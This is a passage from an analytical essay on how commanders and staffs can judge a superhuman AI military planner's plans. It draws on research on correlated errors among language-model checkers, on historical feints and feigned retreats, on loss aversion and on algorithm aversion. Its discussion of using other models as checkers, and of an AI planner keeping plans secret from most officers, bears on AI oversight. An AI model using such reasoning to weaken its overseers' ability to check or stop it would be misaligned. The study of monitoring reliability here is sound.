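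The table starts from the 25% chance of a fault after a setback and shows how that chance changes when the second planner recommends continuing. It assumes that the second planner approves a sound plan unless it makes an error of its own.

| Correlation between errors | Faulty plans the second planner approves | Chance of a fault after it approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.26 | 33% | 11% |
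| 0.77 | 79% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Spiro's figure probably overstates the shared bias, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which also raises the correlation. The models were also from around 2024. Still, forecasting is much closer to a planner's work than answering multiple-choice questions is, so a value between the middle two rows seems plausible.

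If the second planner recommends stopping, the chance of a fault rises to 75% in every row where disagreement is possible. When two equally reliable planners disagree, one of them is wrong, and before the setback either was equally likely to be the wrong one. The setback makes it more likely to be the first. Shared errors make disagreement rarer, but when it occurs, it is equally strong evidence of a fault. Calibration by disagreement is therefore the stronger half of Hill and Blair's proposal, and a commander should give much less weight to consensus.

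### Larger panels and better questions

Adding planners does little to fix this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences were so ambiguous that people disagreed about them, so clearer questions might give better results.

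Even on clear questions, models can all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems. When every model gets a problem wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. A staff that measured only how often pairs of its planners failed together would likewise underestimate how often all of them did.

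A majority can outvote the planner that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A lone dissenting planner's view may therefore be worth considering, though someone still has to work out whether it is right.

It also matters what the other planners are asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether software repairs would succeed. The models all agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. When the researchers asked them to look for bugs first, unanimous agreement fell to 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Most agreements were still wrong, but there were far fewer wrong ones. A headquarters could likewise ask its second planner how to defeat the operation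 before asking whether to continue.

Another easy check is to ask each planner the same question in opposite forms. If a planner agrees that the army will still hold the crossing on Friday and also agrees that the army will have lost it by then, one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share errors. The check misses planners that are consistently wrong, and training a model to be consistent makes such errors a larger share of those that remain.

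To be truly independent, planners probably need different simulators, different training methods and, where possible, different intelligence sources. If every planner receives the same false report about the enemy reserve, differences in their design hardly matter. A weaker checker can be more useful than a strong one if its mistakes are unrelated to the first planner's. In the example above, approval from an independent checker that is wrong 30% of the time would lower the chance of a fault from 25% to 12.5%. Approval from a planner that is wrong only 10% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the first planner's, would lower it only to 21%.

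That is a reason to keep human officers on the panel. However, their disapproval of a surprising loss may be nearly worthless even when their approval is informative, because people tend to object to the sacrifices that make a superhuman planner useful. Another candidate for the panel is a program trained specifically to beat the planner. The program trained to beat KataGo lost to amateurs, but it had learned where KataGo's judgement failed.

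### Stopping destroys the evidence

A commander who stops an operation never finds out whether it would have worked, so it is hard to learn from the decision, and the record can become badly misleading.

In the earlier example of 100 campaigns with an 80% chance of success, a commander who cancelled every campaign whose forecast chance of success fell to 50% would cancel 40, including 20 that would have succeeded. The record would show 60 victories, no defeats and 40 disasters apparently avoided. Because the 20 lost victories would not appear in it, the commander would have every reason to keep using the rule.

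The same problem affects the likelihood ratios. To learn how often sound plans suffer unforecast losses, a staff needs examples of plans that suffered them, continued and won. If the commander always stops at the first unforecast loss, the staff will have no such examples and may come to believe that an unforecast loss always means a fault. The planner's reputation could be distorted in either direction, because its completed operations look too good and people may count every cancelled one as a failure.

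Forecasts that came due before the cancellation still count as evidence, and captured documents may later show that the enemy had already ordered its reserve to move. Simulating the rest of the operation is less reliable, because it depends on the assumptions about the enemy that were in doubt.

Exercises offer a better remedy. The umpires can record when the commander would have stopped, then let the plan run to its end. Over many exercises, this would show how many of the plans that commanders would have abandoned went on to win. In a real war, the commander can get that information only by continuing, and soldiers will die if the plan is faulty.

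## Plans that must look like failures to the enemy

An AI planner can make most plans easier to judge by telling more officers which losses to expect and when. It can't safely do that with a feint, because the enemy might find out too. The difficulty is an argument in four steps:

1. A feint works only if the enemy takes it for the real thing.
2. The enemy sees much of what one's own side sees, such as who attacks, who runs and who dies.
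3. So whatever tells one's own commanders that it is a feint must be something the enemy can't see.
4. Everyone who learns the secret might give it away.

If most officers watching a feint have only the evidence the enemy has, a feint good enough to fool the enemy should fool them too. They may then call it off, send reserves to rescue it, or fail to exploit it when it works.

### How far the argument holds

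A plan can sometimes work even when the enemy doesn't believe the attack is a major one. On 25 July 1944, Canadian troops attacked Verrières Ridge, south of Caen in Normandy, on the same morning as a much larger American attack further west. *The Breakout Begins*, a chapter of Canada's official history of the war, quotes a German war diary entry from 8:45 that morning. By then, the German headquarters had correctly concluded that this was not the major attack it expected, partly because Allied aircraft had not appeared in strength. Even so, the Germans moved no armoured division from there to the American sector until 27 July, as the Allies wanted, because they believed that large British armoured forces were still waiting nearby.

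The second step also overstates what the enemy sees. In October 1944, Japan used four aircraft carriers as a decoy in the Philippines. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf*, they had few planes aboard, which the Japanese crews could see but the Americans could not. The enemy does know more about where its own reserves are going. A commander who finds this out can learn whether the feint is working without the enemy knowing that anyone is watching.

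The plan has to stay secret from one's own officers only until the enemy has sent its reserve the wrong way and can't bring it back in time. In a feigned retreat, hundreds of horsemen have to know the plan so that they turn round at the right moment. They can share it safely because the secret may need to last only minutes.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. If each person has an independent 1% chance of giving the secret away, telling five people creates a 4.9% risk and telling 70 creates a risk of about 50%. At Acre in July 1191, Saladin attempted a diversion so that his besieged garrison could slip out through the crusaders' lines. The escape failed because a single informant, an anonymous citizen, had been writing to the crusaders about the garrison's plans, and the crusader kings posted guards around the walls (Titterton, 2019, *Trickery and Deception in Medieval Warfare*).

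By the same arithmetic, a planner has little reason to hide a feint from the one commander who can stop it. Telling a sixth person raises the risk only from 4.9% to 5.9%, which is usually worth accepting to keep the commander from cancelling the operation halfway through.

### Which signs can stay private

The planner's forecast of the losses and the enemy's reaction can stay private if only one or two officers hold a sealed copy from before the operation starts. At least one of them needs the authority to stop the operation, because the commander who decides whether to stop it must be able to read the forecast.

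A planner can also observe the enemy's reserves without the enemy knowing, as long as the source stays secret. During the Second World War, the Allies read many enemy radio messages and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. O'Keefe (2006), in *Pushing Their Necks Out*, argues that newly released intelligence of this kind can explain orders that had looked ill-conceived, such as those behind a costly advance in August 1944 by the Black Watch, a Canadian infantry battalion.

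Historians have similarly revised their understanding of the July attack on Verrières Ridge. In *Fifth Brigade at Verrieres Ridge*, Copp (1992) wrote that prisoners had revealed nothing about the strength or location of the tank units supporting the German infantry. In *The Toll of Verrieres Ridge* (2017), he cited O'Keefe for the view that intelligence, including Ultra, had given a fairly complete picture of the enemy's forces. An officer on the slope could hardly have guessed what the generals knew if historians took decades to learn it.

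The enemy is supposed to see how the troops behave, so their behavior can't be kept secret. The chronicler William of Malmesbury described how Baldwin I of Jerusalem staged a panic near Beirut in October 1100. Baldwin's men picked up the baggage they had just put down, drove the pack animals on and let gaps open in their ranks. An ally watching from a hill would have thought they were beaten. When they had pretended long enough, they re-formed and turned on their pursuers.

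Baldwin's retreat may have been real, at least for a while. Titterton points out that Malmesbury's main source, Baldwin's chaplain, described a fighting retreat followed by a divinely inspired decision to charge, and mentioned no trick.

### Leyte Gulf, where the decoy worked and the main force turned back

American troops landed on the Philippine island of Leyte on 20 October 1944. Japan planned to attack the landing with battleships and cruisers under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita, but Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, which had nearly all the American fleet carriers in the area, stood in the way. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-038-1*, Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa was to draw Halsey north with four carriers and two hybrid battleship-carriers, and he assumed he would lose them.

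He spent 24 October trying to make sure that American carriers found him, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Halsey went after him, partly because Kurita, under air attack that day, had temporarily turned back. CIMSEC's *Kurita Presses On*, an analysis of the battle, explains that Halsey mistook this for a full retreat. Kurita's turn had much the same effect as a feigned retreat, though nobody had planned it as one.

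Kurita knew the plan but didn't know whether the decoy was working. Commander Otani of Kurita's staff told American officers in 1945 that they had planned their communications very carefully, with two or three radio channels linking them to Ozawa, Manila, the shore-based planes and fleet headquarters (*Interrogation Nav No. 41*). Yet they received nothing from Ozawa's force on 24 October. The next day Kurita still hadn't heard that Ozawa had drawn Halsey away, according to Osprey Publishing's *Kurita's Controversial Decision*.

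Ozawa's decoy force did get some news of the main attack, though Kurita's main force had none of the decoy. By about 9:50 on 25 October, headquarters had passed Ozawa intercepted American messages about Kurita's attack on carriers off the island of Samar.

Kurita's one good sign was that his ships had passed through the San Bernardino Strait just after midnight and found it unguarded, which suggested that Halsey had left. But at dawn, about 90 nautical miles short of Leyte Gulf, he met small American escort carriers and mistook them for Halsey's. They belonged to the Seventh Fleet, which was protecting the landing.

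An example with invented numbers shows how much that mistake could matter. Suppose Kurita began the night thinking there was a 50% chance that the decoy had worked, and that the strait was four times as likely to be unguarded if it had. Finding the strait unguarded would raise his estimate to 80%. If Halsey's carriers were ten times as likely to be off Samar if the decoy had failed, believing he saw them there would cut his estimate to 29%. If he had recognised the ships as escort carriers, which would have been there whether or not the decoy had worked, his estimate would have stayed at 80%.

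American commanders were also sending uncoded pleas for Halsey's help, which seemed to indicate that more of his ships were nearby or on their way. The pleas were equally consistent with his fleet having gone too far away to help. CIMSEC puts Halsey's main carrier force roughly 480 nautical miles from Leyte Gulf during its battle with Ozawa. At 25 knots, it would have needed about 19 hours to return, while Kurita, at 20 knots, needed four and a half hours to cover his last 90 miles.

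At 12:36, Kurita turned north, away from the gulf. American forces sank all four of Ozawa's carriers that day. The decoy had worked as its planners wanted, with about the losses Ozawa expected, but Japan gained almost nothing from it.

Historians still disagree about why Kurita turned. *Battle Summary No 40*, a naval history, blames poor communication in a section headed "Communication Failure wrecks the Japanese Plan". Osprey Publishing also mentions that Kurita had no news from Ozawa, but gives more weight to his belief that overwhelming American forces were gathering to destroy him. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 038* credits the heroic fight by the American ships off Samar. The writer Evan Thomas believed Kurita wanted to spare his sailors, according to a reader's comment on the blog Naval Gazing (2026). The reader adds that Kurita was recovering from dengue fever and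 had lost his flagship, which probably affected his judgement.

These explanations are compatible. An admiral who thinks the decoy has failed has more reason to see further deaths as pointless. But Kurita might have turned back even if he had heard from Ozawa and known exactly where every fleet was. Some of Halsey's carriers had not gone north with him, and their aircraft attacked Kurita at about 13:00.

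### Hastings, where nobody can say whether the flight was real

On 14 October 1066, Duke William of Normandy attacked an English army on a hill near Hastings. The English fought on foot behind a wall of shields. According to the chronicles, part of William's army ran away, some of the English chased it down the hill, and the Normans turned and killed them. Historians still dispute whether the Normans ran on purpose.

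The two earliest descriptions disagree about the order of events. In the *Carmen de Hastingae Proelio*, a Latin poem from shortly after the battle, the flight begins as a planned trick. It nearly becomes real when a rumour spreads that Duke William is dead, and he has to take off his helmet to rally his men. In the account by William of Poitiers, the duke's chaplain, the left wing really flees first, then the duke rallies it and it cuts down its pursuers. The Normans remember how well this worked and then pretend to flee twice.

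Titterton notes that later accounts leave out the real flight and keep the trick. Victors would have had good reason to tell the story that way regardless of what had happened.

*The Feigned Flight* (2022), a chapter in Titterton's later book, summarises the case against the retreat having been a trick. Colonel Charles Lemmon argued that troops can't change direction once committed to an attack, that no order could have reached thousands of men fighting hand to hand, and that a retreat by the whole army at once would have been too obvious. John Beeler called the story a hoax by Norman chroniclers. John Marshall Carter thought that the ground made the manoeuvre difficult for cavalry, and that the chroniclers were imitating the Roman military writer Vegetius.

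Lemmon's objections are strong against a single retreat by the whole army, ordered in the middle of the fighting, but much weaker against small groups acting on an agreed signal. R. Allen Brown argued that units of knights who had trained together for years were disciplined enough to feign a retreat. Bernard Bachrach showed that the Huns and Visigoths had done so centuries earlier. Titterton lists 19 feigned flights by Western European forces in medieval chronicles, 12 of them by Normans or their descendants.

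That makes a feigned flight at Hastings plausible, but the list is probably biased. A feigned retreat that failed would have looked like an ordinary defeat, and chroniclers may well have recorded it as one. An army that fled and then won also had a motive to claim that the retreat was planned.

Titterton finds the same uncertainty at Axpoele, near Bruges, in 1128, where William Clito's men fled until a hidden second force struck their pursuers. Galbert of Bruges, whose town was the losing army's base, thought the flight was genuine. He may have been right, or the trick may have fooled him too.

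If William of Poitiers is right, the first flight at Hastings was a failure that gave the Normans the idea for a plan. Someone watching the left wing run could not have known how the Normans would later use the retreat. At that moment, whether the men can still turn round matters more to a commander than whether they meant to run. If an AI planner turned an accidental retreat into a trap, that would be another salvage operation, and an observer could tell that the retreat was accidental only from the planner's earlier forecasts.

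A feigned retreat can become a real rout because the sights that convince the enemy also convince soldiers who don't know the plan. Suppose one apparent rout in ten is feigned and looks exactly like a real one. A soldier who doesn't know the plan should think there is a 90% chance that the army is collapsing, so he has good reason to run before everyone else does. Each soldier who runs makes the next more likely to believe the collapse is real.

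The men who do know the plan are also in danger. They have turned their backs and loosened their ranks, and they may not see or hear the signal to turn around. If the enemy catches up and gets in among them, they may be unable to re-form. In the *Carmen*, a rumour was enough to bring the retreating men close to that point.

### Verrières Ridge, where the attackers did not know the purpose

Troops in a feigned retreat must know they are pretending, but a diversionary attack can be carried out by troops who believe its stated objective is the real one. Operation Spring, the Canadian attack on Verrières Ridge, is a well-documented example, although historians dispute whether it was a diversion.

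General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces in Normandy, issued a directive four days before the attack. He wanted the Germans to expect a major advance in the east and build up their main strength there, so that the Americans could move faster in the west. Lieutenant-General Guy Simonds, whose corps attacked the ridge, later said that he had not thought he was likely to take his objectives. He had understood the operation as a "holding attack", meant to keep the enemy occupied. *The Breakout Begins* records that nobody told this to his divisional commanders, whose orders were to take the ridge and the ground beyond it.

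Officers further down therefore judged the attack by whether it was taking the ridge. Brigadier W. J. Megill, who commanded one of the brigades, said in 1988 that he had suggested calling it off by 8 or 9 in the morning. His superiors kept pressing him to continue, so he passed their orders down. In such circumstances, he said, an officer does what he can and hopes "that someone will see the light and give you some relief".

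The commander of the Black Watch, one of Megill's battalions, had been mortally wounded before dawn, leaving Major Phillip Griffin, aged 24, in charge. Megill thought Griffin's plan looked "a dicey proposition" but did not overrule it. According to a survivor, a captain urged Griffin during the advance to call off the attack, and Griffin replied that the orders were to attack and the battalion would carry on. About 300 men went up the ridge, and no more than 15 got back to Canadian lines. The battalion had 307 casualties that day, including 123 dead.

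Brigadier D. G. B. Cunningham and two of his battalion commanders refused to press the attack on the village of Tilly-la-Campagne, and Copp reports that they lost their commands for it. If the real aim was to hold German tanks in place, they may have been right that the attack was hopeless but still wrong to stop, and they had no way of knowing that.

If Megill had known the purpose, he might have found the losses easier to justify, or he might have argued that the Germans were already pinned down and another attack was unnecessary. That evening he protested against sending in a third battalion, and his argument with his divisional commander turned into a shouting match. The attack went ahead and failed. Simonds then persuaded his superior to cancel the next day's attacks.

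The attackers suffered about 1,500 casualties in Operation Spring, around 450 of them fatal. According to the official history, the operation helped delay the German response to the American breakthrough by 48 hours, but only by reinforcing the effect of earlier operations.

Copp agrees that the attack distracted the Germans, but he disputes that this was the original plan. Montgomery had told General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, that he would not "hold back or wait" for the Americans, and had described a series of blows that would end in an armoured breakthrough towards Falaise. In Copp's view, people later rationalised a failed attack as help for the Americans.

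Simonds's own account, written in January 1946 and published as *Operation “SPRING”* (1992), leaves the dispute unresolved. He defends the holding attack as a way of wearing down enemy reserves, and says it must threaten something the enemy is certain to protect. But he says that his final objective was feasible given what he knew beforehand, and that his troops should have taken the first objectives without heavy casualties. He blames their failure on mistakes in "minor tactics". These claims are hard to reconcile with the official history's report that he had not expected to succeed.

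The orders written before the battle can't settle the question either, because orders for a convincing diversion would also describe a real attempt to break through. A sealed note from 24 July stating which German divisions Simonds hoped to hold, and for how long, would have been much better evidence. Neither Copp nor the official history cites one.

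## Fear of losses and the pull to abort

At Verrières Ridge, Brigadier Megill wanted to stop within hours because of the losses, and he may have judged the battle correctly. But in studies going back nearly fifty years, psychologists have found that people who have just taken a loss often choose badly between stopping and going on, even when they know the odds.

### Two commanders and one lost ridge

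Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found in *Prospect theory* that people tend to avoid risk when they can have a sure gain but gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. In their theory, people judge a result by how far it is above or below a *reference point*, often whatever they have now.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the strength of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students. For a gain or loss of size x, measured from the reference point, the typical student's value function was:

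- gains: v = x^0.88
- losses: v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, which makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 flattens both curves, so losing a second kilometre of ground hurts a little less than losing the first. In one direct test, the typical student would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could also win at least about $202.

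Suppose an army has lost a ridge and 10 km of ground, and two commanders are looking at the same map of the situation. A counterattack has an even chance of regaining all 10 km or losing 10 more.

- The first has accepted the loss and measures from the present front line. Holding is worth 0. The counterattack is worth either +7.6 or −17.1, an average of −4.7, so this commander holds.
- The second still measures from the old front line. Holding means a loss worth −17.1. The counterattack is worth either 0 or −31.4, an average of −15.7, so this commander attacks.

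If ground were all that mattered, the counterattack would be worth making whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The first commander would attack only if the chance were at least 69%, while the second would attack at 46%. In the full theory people also distort probabilities, which moves these thresholds to about 79% and 36%. The parameters come from gambles for money, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect in war than to its size.

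Fear of losses can therefore make a commander either abort a sound plan or gamble on a bad one. In a series of war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, such a gamble could have led to nuclear war. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024) reports that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule, and calls this "gambling for resurrection". It isn't necessarily a psychological error, since leaders who expect to lose power anyway may have little left to lose personally, however terrible the gamble is for everyone else.

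Students in Tversky and Kahneman's study took the risky option in 87% of choices when the probability of a loss was at least 50%, but played safe in 80% of choices when it was 10% or less. A commander may therefore fear a plan with a 5% chance of losing a whole brigade more than they should, but take wild risks to save a brigade they are already likely to lose.

A forecast might weaken both reactions. If the planner has predicted that the ridge will fall on Thursday, the commander's reference point may already include the loss. None of these experiments tested this on commanders.

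### How general is loss aversion?

The curved shape of the value function has held up fairly well. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people become less sensitive to each further gain or loss. Its average curve for losses bends more than the 1992 curve, and using it, the second commander would attack at about 39%. But results varied widely between studies, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

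Gambling when facing a loss may be less common than the theory suggests. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems and found that 84% of people chose the safe option when facing a gain and 56% did when facing a loss. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people avoided the gamble even when facing a loss.

Researchers disagree more about the loss-aversion coefficient. The *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* covers 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the average at 1.955. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) compares this with two lower figures, 1.31 from a separate analysis of 17 studies and 1.07 from critics who re-analysed the larger set using only gambles with equal gains and losses in no particular order. The first commander would demand a 66% chance of success at 1.955, about 57% at 1.31,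 and about 52% at 1.07, which is barely above the 50% that a commander without loss aversion would demand.

Critics think the usual experiments create much of the loss aversion they measure. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) varied the range of gains and losses that people saw, and produced loss aversion, no loss aversion or the opposite. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva and colleagues, 2020) argued that the effect holds even for small losses. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) reproduced those results with the original tasks, but the effect disappeared for small amounts when gains and losses were presented symmetrically and in random order to 2,001 people.

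How much loss aversion a study finds also depends on who takes part. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses $1 on average. Only 28% of students took it, but 60% of a representative sample of Americans did. Across three such samples, about half of participants were *loss tolerant*, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability.

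Young graduates in the representative sample resembled the students, so officers may well be more loss averse than the public. The stakes in war are also large. Still, some commanders will be loss tolerant, and a staff that assumes everyone is too afraid of losses could push these commanders into worse gambles.

### The more often a commander looks

A sound plan shows more losses when people check it more often. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, illustrate this with a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but was happy to take 100 such bets.

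Suppose that losses count 2.5 times as much as gains. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so the colleague should refuse. Two bets together give a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. They are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25 if he sees only the total. If he watches each bet play out, each is still worth −25 to him. With 100 bets, the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000.

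Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*. They used it to explain why people hold bonds even though American shares had earned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926, while treasury bills had earned less than 1%. Investors with the 1992 parameters would find shares and bonds equally attractive if they judged their results about once a year. Many investors feel the gains and losses in each report even though they are saving for a retirement decades away.

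The same arithmetic applies to a commander with a live display. Suppose a sound plan gains an average of 4 km a week, with a standard deviation of 10 km, and each hour's progress is independent of the last. Over 12 weeks it should gain 48 km. In the table, each kilometre gained scores 1 and each kilometre lost scores −2.5, based on the net change since the commander last looked.

| How often the commander looks | Chance that a look shows lost ground | Expected number of such looks | Average total score |
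|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after 12 weeks | 8% | 0.08 | +46 |
| Weekly | 34% | 4 | +7 |
| Daily | 44% | 37 | −108 |
| Hourly | 49% | 983 | −847 |

The campaign is equally good in every row, but a loss-averse commander who checks it once a week will be mildly pleased, while one who checks it every hour will be miserable.

Showing the commander the planner's estimated chance of winning wouldn't solve this. A calibrated estimate has no upward trend, so its falls offset its rises on average, however rarely the commander looks. The commander would also see more of the deep dips that even winning plans go through.

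Experiments mostly support the theory. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) reports that people in laboratory studies generally put 30% to 80% more into a risky asset when they saw its results less often. Professional traders in those studies behaved much like students.

Larson and colleagues then tested professional traders who didn't know they were in an experiment. The traders tried out a new trading platform for two weeks. Some saw the price of a fund every second and others only every four hours, but both groups could trade at any time. The traders who saw prices less often invested 33% more in the fund and made 53% more profit.

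That profit figure doesn't reliably show what a headquarters would gain. The researchers designed the fund to rise on average, so holding more of it was nearly always right. They also advise caution because one week had extreme returns. A third of the people who registered never logged in.

Newer work suggests that being able to change investments often may be a bigger problem than seeing results often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) reports two large studies that varied these separately, and myopic loss aversion came mainly from how often people could change their investments. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2025), by the same researchers, found in an experiment with more than 2,000 people that the effect survives with realistic returns.

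This is hard to reconcile with the traders' results, since they could all trade whenever they liked. Perhaps those who saw a new price only every four hours had little reason to reconsider in between, and so made fewer real decisions.

The distinction matters for a live display. Suppose the commander has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling off the operation each time the display shows lost ground. The commander would abandon this sound plan about 4% of the time with daily looks and about 63% of the time with hourly looks. If Schwaiger and colleagues are right, the commander could keep the display and avoid most of the harm by reconsidering the plan only at fixed times. However, a commander who reconsiders only on Sundays may be slow to stop a real disaster on Monday.

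### When the mistake is a machine's

A commander may also forgive a planner's mistake less readily than a general's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. *Human aversion?* (2025) describes the finding as a tendency to punish algorithms for errors that people forgive in each other.

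A planner that makes sacrifices is especially at risk of losing the commander's trust, even when it is right, because its deliberate losses look like errors.

Later findings are mixed. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people prefer algorithms in some situations, and that aversion is often stronger among experts. A headquarters staffed by experts may therefore be especially averse to an algorithm's plans. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes the aversion partly to a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes, and lists giving users some control over the output as one remedy. With a superhuman planner, that control could do more harm than good, because a staff that changes one step of a plan may feel better about it but remove the follow-up that made an earlier sacrifice worthwhile.

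The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether pictures of aircraft showed friends or enemies. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The advice was sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

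On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets also took more notice of how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. This probably overstates their distrust. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it. Judging by the number of trials, the cadet figure also seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to change their answer. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice. The analysis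 covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet.

The study is therefore better evidence that training helps people resist bad advice than that soldiers refuse good advice. It also can't show how a commander would react to weeks of losses, because participants spent only seconds on each picture.

Refusing good advice can be deadly, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it.

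Senior decision-makers might hesitate too. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room.

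Hill and Blair cite this as a simulation in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations. But the participants were technology and regional experts discussing an assistant that didn't exist, so it shows what such people expect to ask, not how leaders behave under pressure. Asking was also sensible, since the assistant had no track record. One expert had the opposite worry, that nobody might dare to contradict an AI at the table, and compared it to having Henry Kissinger there.

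Chivvis and Kavanagh mention a separate experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that did find people less forgiving of machines. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

### Vicksburg, where Lincoln feared a mistake

Grant's 1863 march on Vicksburg, which Hill and Blair use as a historical parallel, came after several failed attempts to take the city. Vicksburg stood on bluffs above the Mississippi and helped the Confederates keep Union shipping from using the whole river. In December 1862, Confederate cavalry destroyed Grant's supply depot at Holly Springs, and Sherman's assault at Chickasaw Bayou, just north of the city, failed.

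Grant spent the winter looking for a water route around Vicksburg. His men tried to dig a canal across a bend in the river and to open a route through Lake Providence. A Confederate fort stopped an expedition through Yazoo Pass. On Steele's Bayou, the Confederates felled trees across the channel and nearly trapped the Union gunboats, which Sherman's infantry had to rescue. By spring all four attempts had failed, and newspapers were calling for Grant's removal.

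Grant wrote in his memoirs that he had never had much confidence in these expeditions. That may be true, but he was writing about twenty years after he had won.

Grant's next plan was to march down the west bank, have ships run past the city's guns at night, and cross the river to the south. Sherman thought this would put Grant in a position that an enemy would be "glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him into. Sherman wanted to go back north and start again from a secure base. According to the memoirs, Grant replied that the country would see going back as another defeat. Here Grant sounds rather like the second commander at the ridge, who gambles because stopping would mean accepting a loss. Sherman obeyed, which Hill and Blair attribute to his trust in Grant.

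Grant crossed on 30 April and won at Port Gibson the next day. He then turned north-east, between the Confederate army defending Vicksburg and another that General Joseph Johnston was assembling at Jackson. He captured Jackson on 14 May, defeated Vicksburg's defenders at Champion Hill on 16 May, and reached the city by 18 May. Two assaults failed, so he laid siege, and Vicksburg surrendered on 4 July. Some historians think the story that he abandoned his supply line is exaggerated, because wagons kept bringing ammunition and some food from the river.

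President Lincoln wrote to Grant nine days after the surrender. According to *Abraham Lincoln to Ulysses Simpson Grant, July 13, 1863*, he had favoured running past the guns from the start and never had any faith in the Yazoo Pass expedition, though he hoped Grant knew better. He had then expected Grant to go down the river and join General Nathaniel Banks. When Grant turned north instead, Lincoln "feared it was a mistake". He now acknowledged "that you were right and I was wrong".

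Lincoln doubted two of Grant's moves, and he was right about Yazoo Pass but wrong about the turn north. His unease was no more reliable a sign of a bad plan than the Go experts' reactions to AlphaGo were.

Slow communications may also have protected the plan. Grant wrote in his memoirs that on 17 May an officer brought him a letter from Henry Halleck, the army's general-in-chief, ordering him to go back and work with Banks. The letter was six days old, and Grant answered that it had come too late. With a live display, Halleck might have been able to stop the march while it still looked reckless.

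### Atlanta, where Davis changed commanders

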